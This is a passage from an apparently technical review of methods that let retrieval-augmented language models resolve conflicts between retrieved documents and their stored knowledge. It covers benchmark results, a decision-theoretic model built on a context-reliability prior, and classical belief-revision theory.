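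These methods need access to a model's scores or activations, which many commercial services don't provide. Work on them continues with open models, and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) proposes another form of contrastive decoding, the family of methods that includes CAD.

### Muting the layers that carry memory

*ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the influence of memory by switching off some of the model's feed-forward (MLP) blocks, which earlier research linked to factual recall. In Llama 3 8B, some of these blocks in the middle and later layers were more active when the model's answer contradicted the context. ParamMute switches off the eight blocks with the largest difference in activity, then trains the model to give the answer in the context and to assign that answer a higher probability with the context than without it.

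The researchers built a test called CoFaithfulQA from six existing question collections. They asked the model each question several times without documents and kept the questions where its most common answer contradicted an accurate passage, so following the passage is always right in this test. Averaged over the six collections, ParamMute raised the share of answers that matched the passage from 63.4% with ordinary RAG to 69.5%, and lowered the share that matched the model's memory from 10.9% to 6.2%.

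The muting itself accounts for only part of these results. With the same training but no muting, 69.5% of answers matched the passage and 7.0% matched the model's memory. DDR, a rival training method, also had 69.5% matching the passage, with 6.9% matching memory. Muting random blocks instead of the chosen eight resulted in 67.7% matching the passage, so the choice of blocks does make some difference.

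A drawback of muting is that the finished model, when given no document, gave correct answers a much lower probability than the original did. Muting ten or more blocks also made the model much worse at using documents, which suggests that these blocks do more than store facts.

### Writing out what the model knows

In *FaithfulRAG*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) argue against suppressing a model's memory because doing so can make the model misread its documents. They counted two kinds of error on altered passages from the question set SQuAD. With ordinary RAG, the model wrongly kept its stored answer in 16.4% of cases and took a wrong answer from the passage in 7.1%. A decoding method that favours the context reduced the first kind of error to 9.0% but raised the second to 16.4%, so total errors rose slightly.

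FaithfulRAG uses the model's knowledge to find the relevant part of a document:

1. The model lists what it would need to know to answer, writes a short passage from memory, and extracts individual facts from it.
2. A search finds the parts of the document most similar to those facts, including parts that contradict them.
3. The model drafts an answer from those parts and judges whether they are sufficient. If not, it adds material from the rest of the document.
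4. It reasons through the combined text to a final answer.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. "Best rival" is the highest score among the other methods tested on that model.

| Test | Ordinary RAG | CAD | Best rival | FaithfulRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithEval | 63.3 | 66.2 | 68.1 | 79.8 |
| RealtimeQA | 67.3 | 61.9 | 76.9 | 81.4 |
| MuSiQue (altered) | 67.8 | 72.6 | 77.2 | 79.9 |
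| SQuAD (altered) | 69.5 | 71.2 | 77.0 | 86.3 |

With Qwen2.5 7B, rival methods did slightly better than FaithfulRAG on RealtimeQA and MuSiQue. When the passages didn't conflict with memory, FaithfulRAG improved Llama's accuracy by 1.3 to 1.4 points, while CAD reduced it. A version with only ordinary step-by-step reasoning averaged 64.8% on the four tests, compared with 81.9% for the full method, so the benefit doesn't come from lengthy reasoning alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plain reasoning makes the model less likely to rely on contradictory passages.

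FaithfulRAG is still designed to make a model follow the document. The model could write down the right answer in the first step and then replace it with a false one from the document, and this would count as a success on the altered test sets.

*Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) treats the model's knowledge as another source that may be right. The model writes a passage from memory, or declines if it has nothing reliable to add. It then groups this passage and the retrieved ones by whether they agree, identifies conflicts between groups, and discards irrelevant text. Finally, it proposes an answer for each group and chooses the one it judges most reliable.

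In one example, the question was who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model's own passage and one retrieved page named Zachary Levi. Four other pages named Jason Lee, and the model correctly chose Lee.

The researchers tested the method on about 1,000 questions, each with ten real Google results. They didn't plant any errors, and they scored each answer against the collections' reference answers, regardless of which source it came from. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

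| Model | No documents | Ordinary RAG | Best rival | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.5 | 55.5 | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.3 | 53.7 | 57.6 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-Large | 51.1 | 54.7 | 59.5 | 59.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 40.2 | 48.3 | 51.2 | 51.3 |

For 19.2% of the questions, Claude was right with the documents or without them, but not both. The answer from memory was right in 47.4% of these conflicts and the answer with documents in 52.6%, so always choosing the same source would have been right only about half the time. Astute RAG chose correctly in about 80%. This improvement accounts for roughly five of the 6.2 points that Claude gained over ordinary RAG.

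Astute RAG relies on the model's judgement, and with the smallest model it scored only 0.1 points higher than the best competing method. Removing the labels that told the model which passages came from its own memory lowered Gemini's score by only 0.6 points.

### Training a preference

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes a method called Knowledgeable-R1. Unlike prompts and decoding rules, it changes the model's weights, using reinforcement learning to make rewarded answers more likely.

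One method trains the model by having it answer each question with and without a retrieved passage. Correct answers earn a reward, and the method compares the rewards of the two answers. If the passage was misleading and the model's memory was right, training makes the model more likely to give the stored answer even when it sees the passage.

Suppose the method compares a right answer, which earns 1, with a wrong answer, which earns 0. The usual scaling changes these scores to +1 and −1. If the wrong answer came from memory, the method multiplies its penalty by a factor between 0.01 and 1. This keeps the model from no longer relying on its memory just because most passages are helpful. On the main dataset, ConFiQA, the factor settled at 0.01 within eight training steps, so training barely penalised wrong answers from memory.

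ConFiQA contains both accurate and altered passages, and the researchers counted the true answer as correct for both. The table shows Qwen2.5 7B's average accuracy across ConFiQA's three parts.

| Method | Accurate passages | Altered passages |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| Ordinary RAG | 68.8% | 10.9% |
| CK-PLUG | 70.0% | 9.2% |
| Astute RAG | 69.7% | 10.1% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78.3% | 24.2% |
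| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2% | 36.9% |

Knowledgeable-R1 was clearly the best on altered passages and scored about one point below ordinary reinforcement learning on accurate ones. The comparison with CK-PLUG and Astute RAG is less fair, because the two reinforcement learning methods were trained on ConFiQA, with equal numbers of accurate and altered passages. Astute RAG's poor result on altered passages also shows how much its success depends on the model and the documents.

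Knowledgeable-R1 scored 36.9% on altered passages, while the original model scored only 28.0% without any passage, so relying on memory can't fully explain the higher score. Training probably also improved the model's recall or taught it to use clues left by the alterations.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, train a small addition to the model. Their system, TCR, scores whether the question and the passage cover the same topic, whether they agree factually, and whether the model could answer without the passage. It gives the model these three scores through a short trained prompt. With TCR, misleading passages overrode the model's memory 29.3 percentage points less often than with ordinary prompting, and the model filled gaps in its knowledge from a passage 21.4 points more often. It's unclear how the factual agreement score works on real questions, because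 a question usually states no fact for a passage to contradict.

### What a model should aim for

Researchers such as Shi, Huang and Zhang and their colleagues have good reasons to want models to follow the supplied text. Documents can be newer than the weights, and a reader can check a document but not a model's memory. In some tasks, the text also defines the right answer. For example, a contract summary should give the contract's terms, however unusual they are.

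The argument for protecting a model's correct memory is that documents are often wrong. In Astute RAG's test, following the documents would have given the wrong answer in almost half of the conflicts. But this protection works only if the model can distinguish correct memory from incorrect memory, and its confidence is unreliable for facts that have changed since training. Users also can't inspect the basis for that confidence.

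Wang, Feng and colleagues argued in 2023 that a model should give one answer from each source and let the user decide. This keeps the contradiction visible and suits people who know the subject or can look further. It is less useful to someone who asked because they didn't know the answer, and an agent filling in a prescription form can enter only one dose. The task is also difficult for models, as it was for GPT-3.5 in the study's test.

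With CK-PLUG, the method in *Parameters vs. Context*, the operator chooses which source the model favours, because document quality varies between uses. A hospital that checks every guideline before adding it could set CK-PLUG to favour the documents, while a service that searches the open web could favour the model's memory. This is sensible if the operator knows how reliable the documents are, but a single setting applies equally to every document in the collection.

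Which source a model should favour depends partly on exactly what the user asks. Suppose a document gives the blood pressure target for most adults as below 160/100, while the model's stored knowledge correctly puts it below 130/80. The model should give the document's figure if the user asks what the document recommends, but its stored figure, preferably with a warning about the document, if the user asks what target a patient should have. Many questions don't make clear which the user wants, and in those cases it is probably safest to mention both figures.

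### How the test decides which method looks best

Researchers can use the same dataset to reward opposite behaviour. Huang and colleagues also tested ParamMute on ConFiQA's altered passages, but they counted the answer in the altered text as correct, whereas Knowledgeable-R1's developers counted the true answer as correct. The table shows Llama 3 8B's answers to the single-step questions in Huang and colleagues' test.

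| Method | Answer from the altered text | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 26.2% | 38.5% |
| ParamMute | 81.2% | 3.7% |

ParamMute raised accuracy by 55 points by Huang and colleagues' standard. By the other standard, the same change in behaviour lowered accuracy by about 35 points if the stored answers are the true ones, as the dataset's design implies.

CoFaithfulQA avoids false passages, but it includes only questions that the model's memory gets wrong, so erasing that memory would not lower a method's score. NQ-Swap also rewards following the text, so it can't show the harm that CAD would do with a false document. ConFiQA's altered half has the opposite bias when scored against the true answers, because a model that ignored every passage would do better than one that used them. Pham Van and Tran reduced such bias by testing methods on right and wrong contexts for the same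 questions, and none of the existing methods did well on both.

Astute RAG's test comes closest to ordinary web search because it used unaltered search results and questions that weren't chosen to create conflicts. But its near-even split between memory and documents comes from one model, one search engine and four collections of questions. A newer model would know more of the answers, and questions about last week's news would favour the documents.

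## Decision theory of conflicting sources and its experimental test

The methods in the previous section differ mainly in which source they favour, and their ranking depends on how often the documents are right. Pham Van and Tran describe this dependence with a small mathematical model. Each question has one true answer. The context supplies one candidate and the language model's memory another, though either may supply none. The correct-minus-wrong score is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 for declining to answer. They describe each use of the system, such as a hospital's guideline search, with a single number, the context reliability π.

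### When to answer

Suppose a system gives its best candidate a probability *q* of being right. Its expected score is *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 if it answers and 0 if it declines, so it should answer only when *q* is above 1/2. C. K. Chow published a general version of this rule in 1970.

The threshold of 1/2 assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. If a wrong drug dose does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when *q* − 4(1 − *q*) > 0, or *q* > 0.8. Both thresholds require accurate probabilities. At the 1/2 threshold, a system that assigns 60% to answers that are right only 20% of the time will answer when it should decline.

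### Why a fixed rule's score is a straight line

Pham Van and Tran call a rule fixed if it doesn't take π into account, even if it uses the documents and the model's confidence. Such a rule has one average score on right contexts, S(1), and another on wrong ones, S(0). Its overall score is the average of the two, weighted by how often each kind of context occurs:

S(π) = π × S(1) + (1 − π) × S(0)

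This is linear in π. Suppose rule A follows its documents closely and scores 0.7 when the context is right and −0.6 when it is wrong, while a more cautious rule B scores 0.2 in both cases.

| Context reliability (π) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | −0.47 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Rule B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The lines cross at π of about 0.62, where 0.7π − 0.6(1 − π) = 0.2. Someone who knows π can use B below that point and A above it, so the best available score is flat up to 0.62 and then rises. With more rules to choose from, the best score has more bends, but it is always convex (it curves upwards) because it is the highest of a set of straight lines. A single rule matches it only where that rule is the best choice.

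Under this argument, a fixed rule could still do well on both kinds of context if it could reliably recognise false documents, and its line would then be high everywhere. Pham Van and Tran write that their theory predicts existing methods will fail to do well on both, but it predicts only that the scores lie on straight lines. Only an experiment can establish how high each line is at either end.

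### Prior and evidence

When the two sources conflict, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the context is right rather than memory:

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the context is right ÷ probability of the evidence if memory is right)

If we take logarithms, the prior part is added to the evidence part. The prior part is how often each source is right in such conflicts in this application, and the evidence part is whatever the system can observe about this question.

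The prior odds cover only the cases in which the sources disagree, so they aren't simply π to 1 − π. Suppose the context is right 75% of the time and memory 60%, and their errors are independent. Only the context is right in 30% of cases (0.75 × 0.4), and only memory is right in 15% (0.25 × 0.6). The odds in favour of the context are therefore 2:1, not 3:1. In another 10% of cases, both are wrong. If the two sources always give different wrong answers, the context is right in 30 of every 55 conflicts, or about 55%. Following it in every conflict would score an average of only 0.09.

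Evidence can reverse odds that favor the context. Suppose a model gives the same stored answer in several separate attempts, and this is six times as likely when memory is right as when the context is right. Odds of 2:1 for the context then become 3:1 for memory.

AdaCAD uses a different kind of evidence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions with and without the context. This measure is symmetric, so swapping the two predictions doesn't change it. It can show that the sources conflict, but not which one is right. Suppose a model's memory correctly favours a blood pressure target of 130/80, and a faulty document makes it favour 160/100. In a second case, its memory favours the outdated 140/90, and a current guideline makes it favour 130/80. If the probabilities are split the same way in both cases, the divergence is the same, and AdaCAD pushes equally hard towards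 the document, even though the document is wrong in the first case and right in the second.

Pham Van and Tran prove a more general result. Suppose that, among conflicts, the divergence has the same distribution whichever source is right. Then learning its value doesn't change the probability that each source is right. The expected score of any rule that uses the divergence is therefore a weighted average of the expected scores from always following the context, always following memory and always declining. An average can't exceed its largest member, so the best of these three policies does at least as well as any such rule.

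This proof depends on a condition that symmetry alone doesn't guarantee. A large divergence usually requires a confident memory, and if confident memories are right more often, the divergence would carry some information about which source to trust. Pham Van and Tran therefore measured whether it does.

### GRACE: one question, four contexts

The GRACE benchmark uses questions answerable from Wikidata and supplies the relevant triples as context. Each question appears with four contexts: the correct triples, the same triples without the one that gives the answer, the triples with a wrong answer in its place, and the triples with both the right and the wrong answer. For example, when the question is which Australian state has Melbourne as its capital, the wrong answer is Western Australia. The question and the model's stored knowledge stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the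 context.

Pham Van and Tran tested 13 methods on 675 questions, all 13 with Llama 3.1 8B and nine with Qwen3.5-35B. The table gives correct-minus-wrong scores for ten of the methods with Llama. The plain reader calls the model once, with a prompt that lets it use both sources. USC generates several answers and picks the most consistent one, and GenRead answers from a passage it writes itself, without reading the context.

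| Method | Right answer in context | Answer missing | Wrong answer | Both answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 55.7 | 31.7 | −19.1 | 41.8 | 27.5 |
| USC | 61.8 | 30.7 | −35.6 | 49.2 | 26.5 |
| TCR | 56.7 | 24.7 | −41.5 | 27.9 | 17.0 |
| CAD | 60.3 | 35.6 | −45.5 | 14.7 | 16.3 |
| AdaCAD | 66.8 | 37.3 | −61.5 | 17.3 | 15.0 |
| FaithfulRAG | 60.9 | 25.2 | −66.4 | 37.2 | 14.2 |
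| TruthfulRAG | 58.1 | 26.5 | −58.1 | 24.3 | 12.7 |
| CK-PLUG | 53.3 | 19.0 | −41.3 | 14.5 | 11.4 |
| Astute RAG | 21.5 | 11.3 | −8.9 | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| GenRead | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 |

No method did well both when the context gave the right answer and when it gave a wrong one. AdaCAD had the best score when the context was right and one of the worst when it was wrong. Relying on memory wasn't a solution either, since Qwen answered 43.4% of the questions correctly and 44.6% wrongly without any context.

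The researchers then looked at the 267 questions that Llama could answer correctly without help, and gave it the wrong context for each.

| Outcome | AdaCAD | CAD | Plain reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 69.7% | 47.9% | 19.9% |
| Declined to answer | 17.6% | 40.8% | 68.2% |
| Right answer | 12.7% | 11.2% | 12.0% |

When the context was wrong, the plain reader mostly declined to answer. AdaCAD turned most of those refusals into errors and recovered almost none of the model's knowledge. When the context for the same questions was right, AdaCAD was correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 81.1% for the plain reader.

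On wrong contexts, AdaCAD's push towards the context at the first word of the answer averaged 0.375 when the model knew the answer and 0.367 when it didn't. This difference is well within the margin of error, so the proof's condition held in this experiment. AdaCAD also scored worse as the push grew, from −38.2 in the third of cases with the smallest push to −79.1 in the third with the largest. That trend disappeared when the researchers averaged the push over every word, so it is weaker evidence than the error rates. The proof doesn't cover CK-PLUG, which uses entropy, and the researchers didn't test whether CK-PLUG's weight depends on which source is right.

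### A system with a stated prior

Pham Van and Tran built a system that collects evidence about the model's memory separately and lets the operator set π:

1. **Write notes.** The model reads the question and the context's triples, then writes down related facts it knows. It does this six times, and facts that appear in more of the runs count as better supported.
2. **Set the confidence.** A small trained network estimates the probability that each note is true and useful. The system turns this estimate into a phrase such as "I am confident" or "I believe".
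3. **Answer from both sources.** The model receives the unaltered context and the notes, and gives the context's answer, its own answer and a conclusion.
4. **Choose.** A trained classifier, the selector, estimates the probability that each candidate is right, adjusts the candidates from the context for π, and answers only if the best one is above 1/2.

The researchers trained the selector on data in which a quarter of the contexts were fully correct, so its probabilities correspond to π = 0.25. For another value of π, the system multiplies the odds of each candidate from the context by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. Suppose the selector gives a candidate from the context a 40% chance, or odds of 2:3. At π = 0.5, the prior odds are three times as high as at 0.25, so the candidate's odds become 2:1 and its probability 67%. The system would therefore give an answer at π = 0.5 that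 it would have declined to give at π = 0.25.

This adjustment is exact if the selector's probabilities are accurate and only π has changed, because the evidence then has the same weight in both uses and cancels out. Candidates from memory keep their original probabilities, which should fall as the context becomes more reliable, so the system relies too heavily on memory when π is high.

The confidence phrases in the second step don't match the probabilities exactly either, because the researchers set the reward for a useful true note at twice the penalty for a false one. The system therefore presents a useful note with a 50% chance of being true as if the chance were 67%, and it says "I am confident" when the chance is about 67% or higher.

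On GRACE, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best existing methods. The researchers then mixed right and wrong contexts in different proportions and set π to the true share. The table shows the system's lead, in points, over whichever existing method did best at each proportion.

| Share of right contexts | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
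| Qwen | 25.7 | 25.8 | 21.3 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama | 10.7 | 11.7 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 0.7 |

The leads at 99% and Llama's lead at 75% are within the margin of error. The comparison favors the existing methods because the researchers picked the best of them after seeing the scores. But they also developed their own system on these questions and trained it on similar ones, so they treat the GRACE results as an upper bound. Many of the false answers are also easy to spot, such as that Vladimir Lenin wrote *The Double Helix*. An outdated dose or a misprinted figure would be harder to notice.

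Most of the gain came from the notes. Without them, Qwen's score fell to 23.6 and Llama's to 20.6, roughly level with or below the plain reader. Presenting every note with full confidence also lowered scores by 7 to 9 points relative to the complete system. So existing methods fell short both because they ignored π and because they didn't draw out the model's stored knowledge.

### Where the system failed

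The researchers froze the system and registered their predictions before testing it on other data. ClashEval pairs 10,942 questions with documents, and 89% of the documents contain a planted error. On this dataset, the system scored −29.1 with Llama, ahead of the plain reader (−40.2), CK-PLUG (−41.3) and TCR (−54.7), but behind GenRead (−9.5), which never reads the document. With Qwen, it scored −22.5, about the same as Astute RAG, and beat the other ten methods by 13 to 33 points.

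All these scores are negative, so a program that declined every question would have beaten every method. The theory's rule is to answer only when the answer is more likely right than wrong, so a system with accurate probabilities should never score below zero on average. With Llama, fewer than a quarter of the system's answers were right. The selector gave its candidate answers an average probability of 49%, but only 18% of them were right. Setting π to the true share of unaltered documents reduced the average gap between stated probability and accuracy only from 0.35 to 0.31.

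Pham Van and Tran attribute this to the selector's training on triples, whereas ClashEval uses prose with altered numbers, dates and names. Raising the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because on altered documents the selector's probabilities didn't rank right answers above wrong ones. With Qwen, the system could answer 93% of questions with an error rate of at most 5% when every document was sound, but only 16% when a tenth had errors. The researchers conclude that the system isn't reliable enough for medical or legal decisions.

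A formatting fault made the Llama results worse. Llama often wrote a drug's name before its dose, and the system kept only the name. The system scored 3.1 when half of the documents were sound, compared with 10.1 for the plain reader. When 90% were sound, the system scored 36.5 and the plain reader scored 62.3.

The second test, Housing Statute QA, has 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing law, and the search found the relevant statute for only about 30% of them. Without documents, Qwen was wrong on 60.5% of the questions. The system scored 2.0 at π = 0.25 and 8.8 at π = 0.99, below the plain reader's 11.4 and well below TruthfulRAG's 18.7. The researchers attribute the low scores to the model having no useful knowledge to add, which fits the rise with π. But guessing would get about half the questions right, so missing knowledge doesn't fully explain an error rate of 60.5%. Some of the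 errors may be answers in the wrong form, because the prompts asked for names of entities. This clearly happened with Llama, since none of the plain reader's 1,000 answers began with yes or no. The Llama test therefore gives little information about the theory.

An earlier version of the system failed on Mintaka, a set of questions that involve comparing, counting and combining facts. It scored 21.8 with Qwen, compared with 45.4 for GenRead. The old selector could choose any entity named in a note, and it answered "Mississippi River" to a question about an author who had piloted steamboats. The researchers removed that option and retrained the selector on more types of question. Each new kind of question or document may require retraining on examples with known answers.

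Agreement among repeated answers can also give false confidence. In all six runs, the model named John Maynard Smith as Richard Dawkins's doctoral adviser, but the adviser was Niko Tinbergen. An outdated fact that appeared thousands of times in the training text would probably look just as well supported. With Qwen, the system scored 16.1 points below the plain reader on GRACE questions about owners, chief executives and other leaders when the context was right, because it sometimes used an outdated memory instead of the context.

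### Choosing π

The operator must supply π, and Pham Van and Tran leave estimating it from unlabelled questions to future work. They suggest 0.25 for unverified contexts, 0.5 for mostly reliable ones and at least 0.9 for curated collections. A hospital could instead check a sample of answers by hand. If 75 of 100 were correct, the true share of correct answers would probably lie between about 66% and 83%, as long as new documents resembled the old ones.

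Setting π too high can lower the score much more than setting it too low. With Qwen on GRACE, the system scored 64 on right contexts and 18 on wrong ones at π = 0.25, and 73 and −64 at π = 0.99. For a fixed π, the overall score changes linearly with the share of right contexts, and these two settings score the same when about 90% of contexts are right. Below that share, π = 0.25 does better. The exact figure applies only to GRACE, but it suggests that an operator who is unsure what π to use should avoid values close to 1.

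A system could also estimate how far to trust its memory and the context for each question. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) describes one that does this, then uses either, both or neither. This would help when one collection contains both current guidelines and old manuals, but the estimates could be as badly calibrated on unfamiliar documents as the selector's were.

A single probability of 50% can mean that strong evidence points both ways or that there is hardly any evidence. *ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) uses Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets part of a belief remain uncommitted, to separate the two cases and decide when to abstain.

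### Does only π change between uses?

The theory assumes that right contexts look the same from one use to another, as do wrong contexts, and that only their proportions differ. The GRACE mixtures satisfy this assumption because they were built from the same right and wrong contexts in different proportions. ClashEval doesn't satisfy it, and the selector's probabilities were far off on that dataset.

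Even with the same π, the kind of error matters. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) derives how far a source's answer should shift the odds. For a source with reliability *r*, the odds of its answer *v* against a rival *y* should change by the factor

*r* ÷ [(1 − *r*) × *e*]

where *e* is the probability that the source, when it errs and *y* is true, gives *v*. Suppose two collections are each right 75% of the time. The errors in one are random misprints, spread evenly over ten wrong figures, so *e* is 0.1 and its answer multiplies the odds by 30. The other collection is full of old guidelines, and 90% of its errors are the same outdated target. When it gives that target, the factor is only 3.3. Both collections have the same π, but a conflict with the second is much weaker evidence against the model's memory.

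The reliability of memory also changes. Memory was useful for many GRACE questions and harmful for housing law. If the model learned from web pages similar to the documents, its memory may contain the same errors, and then no conflict appears. Someone who plants false documents can target questions on which the model is unsure. It therefore seems unrealistic to expect one number to describe a new use. The assumption is more plausible within one stable use, such as a clinic whose documents keep the same format and sources while their error rate varies.

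Pham Van and Tran recommend a π of at least 0.9 for laws, news, clinical guidance and other facts that change, because the context is usually newer than the model's memory. At that setting, their system has little advantage over methods that follow the context. It is therefore mainly useful for protecting correct memories from bad documents, not for helping a model accept updates.

### The classical theory of belief revision

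Philosophers and computer scientists studied how to accept new information without contradiction long before language models existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), last revised in July 2026, describes the dominant theory, AGM. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the theory in 1985, and it is named after their initials. AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes all their logical consequences. The agent can add a sentence (expansion), withdraw one (contraction), or add one and give up whatever contradicts it (revision). To revise by *p*, the agent first withdraws "not *p*" and then adds *p*.

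One of AGM's basic requirements, called Success, is that the agent always accepts the new sentence. For a language model, this would mean always following the context, which suits only reliable documents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Success as the most controversial basic requirement for revision, and later theories drop it. In semi-revision, the agent accepts a contradictory sentence only if it has more value than the beliefs it would replace. In screened revision, the agent never gives up a core set of beliefs. In selective revision, the agent can accept part of a sentence, for example that a target of 160/100 applies to some patients but not to all.

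These theories don't supply a π. They define consistent choices but leave open how credible a source is. They do address what else the agent should change after accepting a new fact, which Pham Van and Tran's model leaves out. In one example from the encyclopedia, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. A closed-book test at this point would find no difference between them. But Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob expects her not to.

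It isn't obvious that any of this applies to language models. Chen and colleagues borrow AGM's vocabulary for their five-step prompt but point out that the theory doesn't describe what happens inside a model. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) tests a case closer to contraction, in which someone withdraws the evidence for an answer without asserting the opposite. A model should then drop the answer only if nothing else supports it.

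Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, examine what rational revision would require of a model and list 12 open problems. One is that a typical edit, such as "The Space Needle is in London", comes without a source or any evidence. Whether the model should accept it depends on who is asking, and standard tests of editing don't record that. Another is that a fact can have several possible consequences. If a reliable source reported that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian or both something else. It is also unclear whether a model has one set of beliefs to revise or imitates the many people who wrote its training text.

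To get a clear standard of correctness, Hase and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on sentences about an artificial world in which some facts make others more likely, such as where a person studied and their occupation. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences and gave each new fact an explicit weight, so they could calculate exactly how far every related belief should move. Then they edited single facts in the language model's parameters.

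The edited model gave the new fact correctly every time. When that fact should also have changed the most probable answer to a related question, the model got the related answer right only 1% of the time. For instance, after an edit to where one woman had studied, her most likely occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't make the change. The model had only 83 million parameters and the researchers used one editing method, so larger models may do better. Still, the test shows the editing failures described earlier more precisely, because the correct probabilities are known.

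Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs from the context. An operator therefore can't assume that a model will apply π correctly just because the prompt states it. Pham Van and Tran's system does that calculation in ordinary software, after the model has written its candidate answers.
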